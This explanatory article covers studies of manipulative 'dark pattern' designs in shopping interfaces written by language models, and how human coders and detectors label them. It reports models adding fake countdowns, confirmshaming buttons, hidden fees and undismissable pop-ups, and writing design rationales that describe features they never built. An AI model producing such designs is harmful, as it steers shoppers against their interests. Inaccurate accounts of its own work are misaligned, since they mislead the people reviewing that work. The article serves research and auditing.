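# Automated auditing of AI-generated user interfaces for manipulative design

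## What is manipulative design, and what does an audit of a generated interface examine?

Manipulative design is interface design that steers, pressures or misleads people against their own interests. For example, a shopping site may preselect a paid option, or let people join with one click but require a phone call to cancel. Harry Brignull, a user-experience designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010, and other writers prefer "deceptive patterns" or "deceptive design". Most research concerns sites and apps designed by people, but language models now write them too, and the same manipulative designs appear in their output. An audit of a generated interface checks, by hand or with software, whether it contains a manipulative design and, if so, which one.

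Researchers have never settled on one definition of manipulative design. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, 2021) compared 19 definitions from papers, legislation and regulators' reports. Eight left out the designer's role, ten mentioned neither benefit nor harm, and nine named no characteristic of the interface. *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Santos and colleagues, 2024) defines dark patterns as design choices that subvert, impair or distort a user's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, "regardless of the designer's intent". Because this definition doesn't depend on intent, it can be applied to generated pages, which may have no designer in the ordinary sense.

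### The Gray ontology

Gray and colleagues collected 262 named patterns from academic and regulatory lists and merged the ones that overlapped. The resulting classification, the Gray ontology, has three levels. At the top are 5 broad strategies. Below them sit 25 "meso-level" patterns, each an angle of attack such as hiding information, and then 35 "low-level" patterns, which describe a specific execution on the screen, such as slipping an unwanted item into the basket. (That makes 65, though the paper's abstract gives 64.)

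The examples below all come from generated interfaces. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, had four language models produce more than a thousand components, meaning single functional parts of a shopping site, and pictured one for each strategy:

- Interface interference privileges some actions over others, or makes relevant options hard to find. One sign-up form collected names and email addresses without explaining how the shop would use them.
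- Forced action makes people do something extra before they can continue. A membership form appeared once a shopper had put items in the cart, and it had no close button.
- Social engineering exploits cognitive biases and the wish to follow social norms. A cancellation component dwelt on the benefits the member was about to lose.
- Sneaking hides, disguises or delays important information. A product list displayed high ratings but not the number of reviews behind them.
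- Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be. A shopping cart offered no way to remove an item or reduce its quantity.

Some of these are mild, and a reader may doubt that a missing review count is manipulative. Gray and colleagues expect detection to work at the low level, because its entries describe things on the screen or changes over time. They meant the list to grow, and Chen and colleagues added an entry, "no way back", for components that don't let people undo a step.

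### From a prompt to a page

A language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text from the internet. A web page is also text, written in three languages. HTML defines the content and its structure, CSS sets colours, sizes and positions, and JavaScript controls behaviour, such as what a click does or how a timer runs. When someone asks for a page, the model writes this code piece by piece, and a browser turns it into something people can see and use.

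The request usually leaves most of the design open. Chen and colleagues told the model to act as an expert web developer and produce one HTML file with the CSS inside. They asked it to imitate a real shopping site closely and to write real text instead of placeholders. They described the specific task in a single sentence, such as a request for a component that allows users to cancel a membership. The model had to supply the rest, including the wording and colour of each button.

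Generated interfaces can contain manipulative designs that nobody requested. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build pages for a fictitious shoe shop with ChatGPT, using neutrally worded goals that still favoured the seller, such as getting more people to buy the product. Every site contained at least one manipulative pattern. Chen and colleagues also ran a condition that named nobody's interests, and patterns still appeared.

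Explanations for why manipulative designs appear in generated interfaces are conjecture. Krauß and colleagues suggest that models trained on web pages "may reproduce" the manipulative designs in them. Web pages do contain such designs. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) crawled about 11,000 shopping sites and found patterns on at least one in nine. Chen and colleagues guess that attention-grabbing elements appear in their sample perhaps because they are common in the training data, or perhaps because they are easy to write in code. Neither Krauß's team nor Chen's traced a generated pattern back to a training page.

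There is also some evidence that models don't simply copy human designs. Social engineering made up 91% of the instances in the 2019 crawl but only 14% of those in the generated components, where interface interference dominated. The comparison is rough because it sets whole sites against isolated components and translates one classification into another, but simple copying should have produced a mix closer to the human one.

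### A cancellation dialog as a running example

Suppose a model, asked for a membership-cancellation dialog, produces one with these four features:

- The dialog opens with "Pause my membership instead" already selected.
- The button for declining the offer reads "No thanks, I don't care about saving money".
- A clock counts down ten minutes to the end of a special offer, and starts again at ten whenever the user reloads the page.
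- The next page, after the user has confirmed, discloses a cancellation fee for the first time.

The dialog is invented, but it closely resembles components in Chen and colleagues' sample. One cancellation component warned that promotional pricing might not be available if the member came back, and the most extreme ones offered "Pause Membership" but no way to cancel.

In the Gray ontology, the preselected option is an example of Bad Defaults, a meso-level pattern under interface interference. The decline button is an example of Confirmshaming and the clock is a Countdown Timer, both low-level patterns under social engineering. The late fee belongs with Hidden Costs, under sneaking. The ontology's chart lists Confirmshaming under a meso-level entry named Shaming, but its appendix lists it under Personalization.

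### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor can examine the source code, a screenshot of the rendered page, a recorded flow (the sequence of screens and actions as someone carries out a task), or the design rationale (the model's written explanation of what it built).

| Feature of the dialog | Source code | Screenshot | Recorded flow | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected "pause" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the model mentions it |
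| Guilt-laden button | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the model mentions it |
| Restarting countdown | Yes, if the file includes the timer's script | The clock, but not the restart | Yes, if the recording includes a reload | Only if the model mentions it |
| Fee on the next page | Only with the next page's code | No | Yes, if the recording gets that far | Only if the model mentions it |

Source code contains the exact wording and default settings, and it can reveal behaviour that has not happened yet. For example, if a script sets the deadline to "ten minutes from now" on every load, an auditor can tell that the countdown is fake without reloading the page. Appearance is hard to judge from code, because many styling rules combine in the browser to determine whether the cancel link is legible or covered by a banner. A real site also fetches much of its content from a server, so that content is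 missing from the page's code.

A screenshot shows how an interface looks, such as which button dominates, but it records only one moment. A recorded flow can capture the many patterns that unfold across screens, such as a service that is easy to join and hard to leave, or a prompt that returns after every refusal. However, the recording covers only the path that somebody took, and it needs working pages, while a lone generated component has no next page to visit. Chen and colleagues also left out JavaScript to keep hand-labelling feasible, and they acknowledge that they may have missed manipulation that depends on it.

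After labelling a first batch of 30 components, the researchers found that pictures were not enough, so they asked the model for design rationales by adding three questions to the prompt: how does the component look and why, what triggers its appearance, and what can users do with it? The answers changed some verdicts. For example, a membership form is harmless when a visitor has asked for it, but it seems manipulative when the model explains that the form appears "after browsing the site for a set time" and provides no way to dismiss it.

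A model's rationale is also generated text, so it may not accurately describe how the model arrived at the design or what the code does. In components without JavaScript, for example, a timed trigger appeared in the rationale but not in the code. An auditor who counted that trigger would be judging a feature the model never built. Auditors can also get rationales only if they can question the model, which they can't do for most sites already online.

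### Intent, effect and form

Behind the disagreement over definitions are three different tests of manipulation, and one dialog can pass some and fail others.

The first concerns intent. *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (Baroni, Puska and Pereira, 2026) treats deceptive patterns as intentional decisions that benefit a third party at the user's expense, and separates them from "anti-patterns", which are bad designs that come from inexperience. On this view, a cart without a remove button is deceptive if the shop left the button out on purpose, but only badly designed if the developer forgot it. A generated cart fits neither case well, because the person who wrote the prompt may never have thought about removing items, and the model's explanation is weak evidence of a purpose. Baroni and colleagues add that a purely technical analysis cannot uncover intentions. If they are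 right, a detector that has only code and pixels cannot apply this test.

A design can be judged by its effect on users. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as Krauß and colleagues quote it, covers practices that "materially distort or impair" people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices. To measure that effect for the cancellation dialog, a researcher could show it to one group of members and a plain version to another, then compare how many in each group cancelled and how many got the outcome they wanted. Such an experiment would probably give the best evidence of harm, but nobody can run one on every page a model writes.

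The remaining test is of form, and it checks whether the interface has the features listed in a written definition. Detectors, the automated methods that report whether a pattern is present, apply this test. It requires no users and no knowledge of anyone's motives, and an auditor can repeat it on thousands of pages before release.

The form of an interface element does not always show whether it is manipulative. Baroni and colleagues describe a design pattern named "Good Defaults", in which a form comes with common values filled in to save effort. A preselected "pause" option can use the same code. The two differ in whose interest the default serves, which a detector has to infer from context. Many of the ontology's definitions also depend on facts that are not on the page. A high-demand message counts only if it is misleading or false, and a newly generated component has no shop behind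 it to make the message true or false. The restarting clock is easier to judge because the restart shows that the deadline is fake.

The models' rationales complicate this further because they reintroduce something like intent into a test of form. Chen and colleagues counted strongly coloured buttons as manipulative partly because the rationales described the colours as ways to create urgency or boost sales, so an identical button with a blander explanation might have passed.

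### Precision, recall and F1

To find out how well a detector works, researchers compare its verdicts with labels from human coders, who apply written rules. Take an invented test on 200 cancellation dialogs, in which coders found a restarting countdown in 40:

| | Countdown present | Countdown absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raised an alarm | 30 | 20 |
| Detector raised no alarm | 10 | 140 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector found, here 30 of 40, or 75%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 67%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy makes this detector look better, at 170 of 200 dialogs, or 85%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would still score 80%.

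Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of examined interfaces that contain the pattern. The same detector might be run on 1,000 dialogs of which only 40 have the countdown. If it still finds three quarters of those 40 and flags one in eight of the clean dialogs, it raises 30 correct alarms and 120 false ones, so its precision drops from 60% to 20%.

None of these figures covers patterns that the test left out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, drew up a rival classification of 68 types and found that eight detection tools could together identify 31 of them. A tool may score well on the types it has labels for and still always miss a type it has no label for, such as a fee that appears only on the next page. The scores also measure agreement with the coders' labels, so they mean little where coders disagree.

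## How do people code interfaces for manipulation, and how far do they agree?

A detector's score is only as informative as the human labels it is based on, and trained coders disagree about manipulative design, sometimes a lot. In two recent audits, the coders reached respectable agreement only after discussing their differences.

### The steps of a coding protocol

Coding usually starts with a codebook, a written list of patterns and their definitions. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, recommend giving examples and counterexamples for each category. For Confirmshaming, an example might be a button labelled "No thanks, I don't care about saving money", and a counterexample might be one labelled "No thanks".

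The coders then label a small pilot batch independently, because someone who can see a colleague's answer may copy it. The team measures how often the labels match, discusses the mismatches and rewrites the rules that caused them. It repeats this with fresh batches until agreement seems high enough, and then labels the rest. If several people label every interface, they settle the final labels by majority vote or further discussion. Alternatively, the coders can divide up the remaining interfaces and each label a share alone, which takes less work.

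Revising a codebook can also change what an audit can detect. In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of AI companion apps, the researchers reworded unclear questions after the first round and split one very common answer into two questions. They also dropped questions that had drawn few or no annotations. Dropping questions keeps the form short, but later rounds can no longer record the patterns those questions covered.

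### Cohen's kappa

Two coders will sometimes agree by luck, so raw agreement overstates how well they share a set of rules. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the coders agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. To get p_e, we assume that each coder keeps the same totals of "yes" and "no" answers but assigns them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

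Suppose two coders check 100 components for a common pattern and then for a rare one:

| | Common pattern | Rare pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 2 |
| Both say no | 40 | 88 |
| Only the first says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.23 |

For the common pattern, each coder says yes to 50 components. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say no another 25%, so p_e is 0.50 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. For the rare pattern, each coder says yes to only seven components. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say no about 86.5% of the time (0.93 × 0.93) and both would say yes about 0.5% of the time, so p_e is 0.8698 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) ÷ (1 − 0.8698), or about 0.23.

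The drop reflects real disagreement about the rare pattern. Between them, the two coders flagged 12 components for it and agreed on two. Nearly all of the 90% agreement comes from components that neither coder flagged.

Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently and give much higher values for the same data. Gwet's AC1, for example, is 0.89 for the rare pattern. However, two people who each flagged seven components at random would average about 0.85 on AC1. Menzner and Leidner therefore advise researchers to choose a coefficient before seeing the results, and to report raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside it.

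On a widely used scale from 1977, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial". The scale was published without evidence for these cut-offs. Kappa also depends on how rare a pattern is, so the same value can occur in quite different situations.

### Krippendorff's alpha for sets of labels

An interface can contain several patterns at once, so a coder's answer is often a set of labels. If one coder lists Bad Defaults, Confirmshaming and Countdown Timer for the cancellation dialog and another lists only the first two, they disagree only in part.

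Jaccard distance measures this partial disagreement. It is 1 minus the fraction of all chosen labels that both coders chose. Here that is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The distance ranges from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no labels in common. If both coders found nothing, their empty sets normally count as identical.

Krippendorff's alpha turns these distances into a coefficient:

α = 1 − D_o ÷ D_e

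D_o is the average distance between different coders' labels for the same component. D_e is the average distance between sets of labels drawn at random from the whole pool. If D_o is 0.15 and D_e is 0.75, alpha is 0.80. Alpha also works with more than two coders and when some coders have skipped items.

Measured agreement depends on the choice of distance. Hamming distance, an alternative, compares the coders on every label in the codebook and counts each label that both left out as an agreement. The two coders above differ on only one label, so with a codebook of 35 labels their distance falls from 0.33 to 0.03. Menzner and Leidner illustrate the problem with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will all agree that it shows no other animal, so adding irrelevant animals to the list raises measured agreement without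 making anyone more reliable.

### Coding generated components and privacy requests

Four people with backgrounds in interaction design coded the shopping components that Chen and colleagues had generated. The coders read the Gray ontology, labelled 30 components and compared answers in two one-hour online sessions. They then added the questions about design rationales, regenerated 15 components for which they needed more context, and wrote a handbook after further discussion.

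The main coding took six rounds. The first author labelled every round and the other three took turns in pairs, so each component should have received three sets of labels. After two rounds the team measured agreement and found much disagreement, though they give no figure, even with a handbook already in place. Some patterns were easy to agree on, while others depended on details such as a component's size or how a user could interact with it. The team then added rules about context to the definitions. For example, "no way back" applied only if the model had described the component as an overlay, since otherwise a user could probably leave with the browser's back button.

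Alpha, calculated with Jaccard distance, averaged 0.82 over the six rounds, which means the coders' label sets differed roughly 18% as much as randomly paired sets would have. That average includes the two early rounds, but Chen and colleagues don't say whether it uses those rounds' labels from before or after the discussion. For the final data, they kept a pattern only if at least two coders had marked it on the same component.

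Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, coded a user flow instead of single components. Californians have a legal right to ask data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, what they hold about them. The researchers wanted human labels for 100 brokers' sites to test a browsing agent against. One person in California recorded the screen and commented aloud while going through each site's request process, stopping before the final submission.

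For each of these recordings, coders first decided whether the site violated a reasonable expectation of clarity and simplicity. If it did, they chose one or more patterns according to how the site impaired the request.

The second step can be hard. In one of the researchers' examples, a privacy policy invites requests "via email or webform" but gives no email address. This counts as either conflicting information or hidden information, depending on whether the address appears elsewhere in the document. Two coders could therefore agree that the defect is manipulative but label it differently because one of them searched further.

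Two coders independently labelled 20 sites and reached a kappa of 0.519. They discussed their disagreements, labelled another 20 independently and reached 0.737. They settled the remaining disagreements on those 40 sites before one of them labelled the other 60 alone. The 100 sites contained 14 kinds of pattern, but the researchers dropped six of them from the agent's test because each appeared fewer than 20 times.

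### What agreement after discussion shows

The agreement score of 0.737 suggests that the coders had developed rules they could both apply to unfamiliar cases, because they labelled 20 new sites without consulting each other. Agreement reached by discussing each item would show only that they could compromise. It is less certain how much their earlier discussion helped, since 20 sites is a small sample and the second batch may have been easier.

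Sun and colleagues also give one kappa for all the patterns together, which can hide large differences between them. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) reported agreement pattern by pattern for 24 texts that people had written with a chatbot. The numbers don't carry over to interfaces, but they varied widely, from 0.111 for sycophancy to 0.630 for tone policing, with a mean of 0.387. Kappa for sycophancy may be low partly because the coders saw it in most of the texts, and kappa drops when nearly every answer is the same, whether yes or no.

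There is no measure of agreement for the 60 sites that one person labelled, and no way to tell from the data whether that coder's standards drifted during the labelling.

Neither Chen's team nor Sun's reports giving its written rules to a newcomer. Coders who have spent hours discussing examples share an understanding that may not be in the written rules, so outsiders might agree with them less. Both teams have published their guides, so someone else could run this test. Menzner and Leidner point out that agreement doesn't establish validity, so even a good result would not prove the labels correct. Coders following a rule that every red button is manipulative would agree almost perfectly but could mislabel most of the buttons.

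### When coders have to search

Coders can easily miss a pattern in a whole app because they must first find the screen that contains it. When they receive a single component, they know where to look.

In *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026) asked 26 research-lab members to look for manipulative designs in cars' dashboard software. The annotators had backgrounds in fields such as privacy, usability inspection and human-computer interaction, and received training that included seven example patterns. They ran software copies of systems from Honda, Volvo, General Motors and Polestar on their own computers. They had no fixed codebook, set route through the menus or time limit. They could also choose which systems to examine, and 19 examined only one.

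Five of the 26 annotators found no patterns. MohajerAnsari and colleagues conclude that even people with specialized training may struggle to detect these designs. That is plausible, but the annotators were unpaid volunteers who could stop whenever they liked, so some may have looked only briefly. One of the five examined only the Polestar system, and the only other person who tried that system reported two patterns in it.

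The annotators who did find patterns often found different ones. No more than half of the 18 who examined Honda's system reported any one pattern. Nine reported a consent screen with no way to decline, five reported a preselected option, and only one reported a disclaimer that data sharing was already on.

These figures aren't enough to calculate kappa, which requires a count of the items that both coders rejected. An annotator who didn't report a screen may have judged it harmless or never opened it. Instead, two of the researchers and an automotive privacy specialist reviewed every report together. They kept a report if the design favoured the carmaker over the user, and excluded designs that were merely clumsy. This left 65 observations of 17 types.

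Low discovery rates create a problem for majority voting. Suppose each of three coders has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle pattern, independently of the others. There is a 66% chance that at least one notices it, but only a 22% chance that at least two do. A rule like Chen and colleagues' guards against one person's eccentric reading, but in a large interface it could also remove most of the subtle patterns. With isolated components the loss is probably much smaller. If the aim is to find as much as possible, it makes more sense to keep every report and have reviewers check each one. The companion-app audit also used several annotators per app for coverage, and its researchers state that "full agreement was not the goal".

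Training can also change what people consider manipulative. In another part of the in-vehicle study, 49 members of the public rated short clips of car and shopping interfaces, all of which contained manipulative patterns. They then took a brief tutorial on such patterns and rated the same clips again. At first they rated the car interfaces more favourably than the shopping interfaces on ten of eleven scales. After the tutorial, the car interfaces kept a significant advantage on only one scale, and their fairness rating had fallen by 1.28 points on a seven-point scale. There was no control group, so some of the change may come from seeing the clips twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted. Still, if a short tutorial can change ratings this much, coders who have had the same training may agree partly because of it.

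### Design rationales as evidence

Chen and colleagues had the models explain their designs to clear up ambiguous pictures, and this may have had a large effect on the results. Nearly a third of the instances they counted were either colours chosen to provoke an emotion or forced registration and sign-in. Previous work had not reported either as frequent, and Chen and colleagues suggest that both may have emerged because the models had to explain themselves.

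How far coders can trust a tool's explanation of its design depends on whether the explanation matches the interface. Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Design Theater*. They gave 24 design tasks to five tools (ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt) and collected the 120 interfaces and the explanations shown to users. From each explanation they extracted the checkable claims, such as a promise of tabs that work from the keyboard, and ignored vague claims of user-friendliness. Two evaluators gave each claim 1 point if the tool had fully built the feature, half a point if it had partly built it and 0 if it had not.

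The average score was 0.75. Imteyaz and colleagues summarise this as roughly 25% of the rationales not being implemented, which is a simplification because partly built features earned half a point. A tool that fully built 60 of 100 promised features, partly built 30 and omitted 10 would also score 0.75. Scores ranged from 0.53 for Firebase Studio to 0.87 for Claude. They were lowest for tasks that centred on interactive behaviour, at 0.66 (hence the paper's figure of 34% not implemented), compared with 0.79 for structure and 0.81 for styling. Before any discussion, the evaluators' ratings had a kappa of 0.70, counting near misses as smaller disagreements, so even checking whether a promised feature exists involves some judgment.

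*Design Theater* did not examine manipulative patterns, and its rationales came from the tools' ordinary output, whereas Chen and colleagues asked specific questions. But the weakness in interactive behaviour is worrying for Chen and colleagues' method. Their components had no JavaScript, so the coders had only the model's description for much of the behaviour. If a rationale describes a close button that the model never built, a coder who relies on the text will overlook an obstruction. The scores in *Design Theater* also cover only the claims a tool made, not the features its explanation left out.

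A rationale is most useful as a list of things to check. A coder can look for a close button in the code, but nothing in the interface can confirm a stated motive, such as creating urgency. Reading the same stated motive will also tend to make two coders agree, whatever they think of the button. A team could measure this effect by labelling a sample first without the rationales and then with them. Chen and colleagues report no such comparison.

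### What disagreement means for a detector's score

Suppose we treat the second coder in the kappa example as a detector and score them against the first. For the common pattern, 40 of the second coder's 50 positive labels match the first coder's, so precision, recall and F1 are all 80%. For the rare pattern, only two of seven match, and all three figures fall to 29%, although accuracy is 90%. A detector with an F1 of 29% on the rare pattern would therefore do as well as a trained person. If it scored 80%, it might have learned the first coder's habits, including the mistakes.

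Menzner and Leidner caution that human agreement is not a strict ceiling on a detector's score. A majority vote cancels some individual errors, so a detector can match the vote more closely than the coders match one another. But disagreement limits how much anyone can conclude from the score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 components contain a pattern, and the coders mark 40 of those plus 10 harmless ones. A perfect detector would get 80% precision and 80% recall, and its ten "false alarms" would be real patterns that the coders had missed. A detector that made exactly the coders' mistakes would score 100% on both measures.

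A gap of two or three points between detectors may therefore mean very little, since a different pair of coders could reverse it. Scores also depend on what evidence the coders had. If they called a button manipulative because of the model's rationale, a detector that receives only a screenshot lacks the evidence behind that label.

Coders agree more when researchers have deliberately inserted the patterns into a page. *Don't Click That* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive interfaces, includes pages made by software that adds known patterns to harmless ones. Three people labelled each sample, and the reported kappas are 0.89 for type and 0.84 for category, well above the agreement between Sun and colleagues' coders on real sites. One likely reason is that a pattern made to fit a category is easier to recognise. Scores on such pages are easier to interpret, but they may be a poor guide to performance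 on ambiguous designs.

Some disagreement is also informative. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a few components remained controversial, and that judgments of them may depend on personal perception. If researchers published every coder's labels along with the majority verdict, others could score detectors separately on clear and contested cases. A detector that misses a restarting countdown that all three coders marked has made an error, but it may not have made one if it doesn't flag a bright green button they disagreed about.

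## How often do code-generating models produce manipulative interfaces?

Two research teams have counted manipulative designs in generated interfaces for online shops. In one study, people asked ChatGPT to make a page sell more, and every page contained at least one manipulative design. In the other, about half of the components contained one even when the prompt didn't mention anyone's interests. These rates depend heavily on what the raters counted as manipulative, and newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

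### Whole pages made with ChatGPT

Krauß and colleagues had 20 participants use ChatGPT to build pages for a fictitious shoe shop that sold well-known brands alongside its own sneaker. Ten built a product catalogue and ten built a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant first asked for a working page, then asked twice for changes that would help the company by getting more customers to choose its sneaker or join the newsletter.

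The researchers wanted the design decisions to come from the model, so they discarded submissions in which the participant mentioned a design element such as a button, told ChatGPT to enlarge or highlight something, or used words like "force". The remaining prompts still favoured the shop. One participant, for example, asked for a page that would make people "more tempted to sign up".

Of the 20 first pages, 14 contained no patterns. After the two commercial requests, all 20 pages had at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. Catalogues averaged six patterns and sign-up pages three. The most common patterns were discounts, visually dominant elements, testimonials and limited-time messages.

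This suggests that the sales goal led to most of the patterns. However, no group revised its page twice without a sales goal, so some of the increase may come from revision itself, which tends to add elements to a page.

Krauß and colleagues added four patterns to the Gray ontology that they described as arguable: discounts, placing one product first, comparisons based on invented data, and sign-ups hidden inside another process. These make up 30 of the 101 instances on the final pages. A catalogue has to put some product first, and a discount in a shop that doesn't exist is neither real nor fake. The invented testimonials could likewise be placeholder text, which would deceive customers only if the shop published it.

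ChatGPT gave almost no warnings, and 16 of the 20 conversations contained no cautionary remark. The closest to a warning was a comment accompanying its suggestion to tick the newsletter box in advance, that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions", which concerns the shop's reputation more than the customer's interests. Yet its explanations often named the psychological mechanism behind a design, such as urgency or scarcity. Most participants didn't notice a problem. Seventeen were satisfied with their page, and only four objected to features such as invented reviews or needless urgency.

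The researchers reran the prompts from five ChatGPT conversations on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The final pages had zero to two manipulative patterns with Gemini and two to six with Claude, compared with one to nine in the ChatGPT originals. The comparison probably makes ChatGPT look worse than it was, because the researchers had picked three of the five conversations for the large number of patterns in ChatGPT's pages. A second run on ChatGPT might well have produced fewer. Gemini also sometimes described changes without making them. Claude gave the only explicit warning about law and ethics, in a reply that also added "several aggressive tactics" to the page.

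### Single components from several models

Because each participant worded the requests differently, Krauß's study can't isolate the effect of the prompt. In *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) used fixed prompts to generate 312 shopping components with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and CodeLlama. One version of the prompt told the model to consider the company's interests, such as raising the share of visitors who buy something. Another listed user-centred principles such as autonomy, and a baseline version mentioned no one's interests. Three designers labelled screenshots of the components and found at least one manipulative pattern in 115 of them, or 37%.

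For *Deception at Scale*, a later version of this research, Chen and colleagues switched to DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model for 15 kinds of component under the same three kinds of instruction, repeating each combination six times. Of the resulting 1,080 components, 603 (55.8%) contained at least one manipulative pattern.

| Instruction | 2025 version (104 components each) | *Deception at Scale* (360 components each) |
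|---|---|---|
| User interests | 33.7% | 46.7% |
| Baseline | 36.5% | 52.5% |
| Business interests | 40.4% | 68.3% |

In the larger study, the business instruction raised the rate by almost 16 percentage points over the baseline, far more than chance would explain. The user-interest instruction lowered it by about 6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.12). Chen and colleagues suggest that a design can follow ordinary usability advice and still be manipulative. For example, the models justified vivid colour gradients on some sales banners as giving high visibility and contrast.

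Between the two versions, the team changed the list of components and the labelling scheme, and began collecting design rationales. Any of these changes could have raised the rate, so the table is not clear evidence that newer models are more manipulative.

Among the four models in *Deception at Scale*, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 (55.9%), Grok 3 Beta (60.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.7%). Only DeepSeek's differences from Grok and Gemini were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues note that the two models with the highest rates were built for step-by-step reasoning, and suggest that such models may be more capable of sophisticated deception. Two models are very little evidence for that, especially since GPT-4.1's rate was nearly as high.

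The kind of component mattered far more than the model. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a pattern, but only 4 of the 72 search panels did (5.6%). Membership sign-up, membership cancellation and account creation also had high rates. The 55.8% average therefore depends on the components and instructions tested, and would have been lower with more search panels and fewer banners. It also isn't a rate for whole pages, which combine many components and so have more chances to contain at least one pattern. On these results, any shop page with a deal banner would have one.

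The baseline rate is surprisingly high compared with Krauß's first pages, only 30% of which contained a pattern, even though a page offers more places for one to appear. The prompts may explain part of the gap, since Chen and colleagues told the models to imitate a real shop closely, and real shops contain manipulative designs. The coding rules probably explain some of it too, because Chen's coders read the design rationales and treated emotive colour as a separate pattern.

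### How much depends on colour

The coders in *Deception at Scale* recorded 1,061 instances of patterns in the 603 components, and 226 of these were colours meant to encourage an action. Many designers would call a bright "Add to cart" button ordinary practice. A button has to have some colour, and a bright one helps people find the control they are probably looking for.

Based on the totals, the rate would be between 34.9% and 55.8% if colour didn't count. It would stay at 55.8% if every component with a colour instance also had some other pattern. If colour was always the only pattern, 226 components would drop out, leaving 377 of 1,080, or 34.9%. The true figure is probably well above that lower limit, because patterns often occurred together. In a set of 360 components that the team analysed for a second study, 86 of the 176 with any pattern had at least two. An exact figure would require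 recounting each component's labels.

Colour may also explain some of the effect of the business instruction. Components made under it had 210 more pattern instances than the baseline. Of these, 175 were interface interference, the strategy that includes colour and visual prominence, and 31 were social engineering. If half of the 175 were only brighter buttons, the business instruction would still have made the components more manipulative, but the effect would be much smaller than in the headline figures.

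Coders for the 2025 version recorded only about a dozen cases of steering by colour, such as a bright "Keep Membership" button in a cancellation component, so its 37% figure hardly depends on them. Readers who don't count steering by colour as manipulative could use that figure as an alternative estimate, at least for the older models.

That estimate has a different weakness, because it depends heavily on missing elements. The coders marked 41 components for having no close button or similar exit, and 24 sign-up forms for not presenting terms of service or a privacy policy. But the researchers had asked for an isolated component without JavaScript, which close buttons usually need to work, and many sites put their privacy policy in the page footer. Some of these components may be unfinished rather than manipulative, although a pop-up that won't close still leaves the user stuck.

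The rate would fall from 37% to less than 2% if it counted only designs that create false beliefs, rather than any design that works against the user. The coders labelled each component in the 2025 version with general attributes, and only 5 of the 312 components were labelled "deceptive", meaning that the design created a false belief. One example is a product presented as discounted without an original price. Another 33 components influenced decisions covertly, mostly through countdown timers or limited-time messages with no stated deadline.

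### Telling the model not to manipulate

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tested whether three other instructions could reduce manipulation. The shortest was to avoid any deceptive or manipulative design patterns. Another gave six rules that paraphrased the strategies in the Gray ontology, such as not hiding important information. The longest gave twelve rules based on human values, including privacy, informed consent and helping users feel calm and in control.

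The team used the models with the lowest and highest rates in the first study, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose six components: two that had often contained manipulative patterns, two from the middle of the ranking and two that had rarely contained any. Each model generated each component six times per instruction, and the team compared the resulting 72 components per instruction with the matching ones from the first study.

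| Instruction | Components with a pattern (of 72) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 39 (54.2%) | 22 | 17 |
| User interests | 41 (56.9%) | 19 | 22 |
| Avoid deceptive patterns | 35 (48.6%) | 17 | 18 |
| Six rules on deception | 33 (45.8%) | 16 | 17 |
| Twelve human values | 28 (38.9%) | 11 | 17 |

Chen and colleagues' statistical test doesn't establish their conclusion that the new prompts successfully reduced deceptive designs. Across the five instructions p was 0.21, so differences at least this large would occur about one time in five if the instructions had no effect. A direct comparison of the human-values prompt with the baseline is also inconclusive. If we treat the components as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from an increase of about 1 percentage point to a decrease of about 31. The 72 components per instruction are too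 few to tell whether the prompt is very effective or does nothing.

The human-values prompt reduced the total by 11 components, all of them from Gemini, whose count halved. DeepSeek's count stayed at 17, so the prompt apparently did not help with that model. Gemini's drop is large enough to take seriously, but it is a result for one model, singled out after the results were known. The researchers had also selected Gemini because of its high count in the first study, so its count might have been somewhat lower in a second sample even without the prompt.

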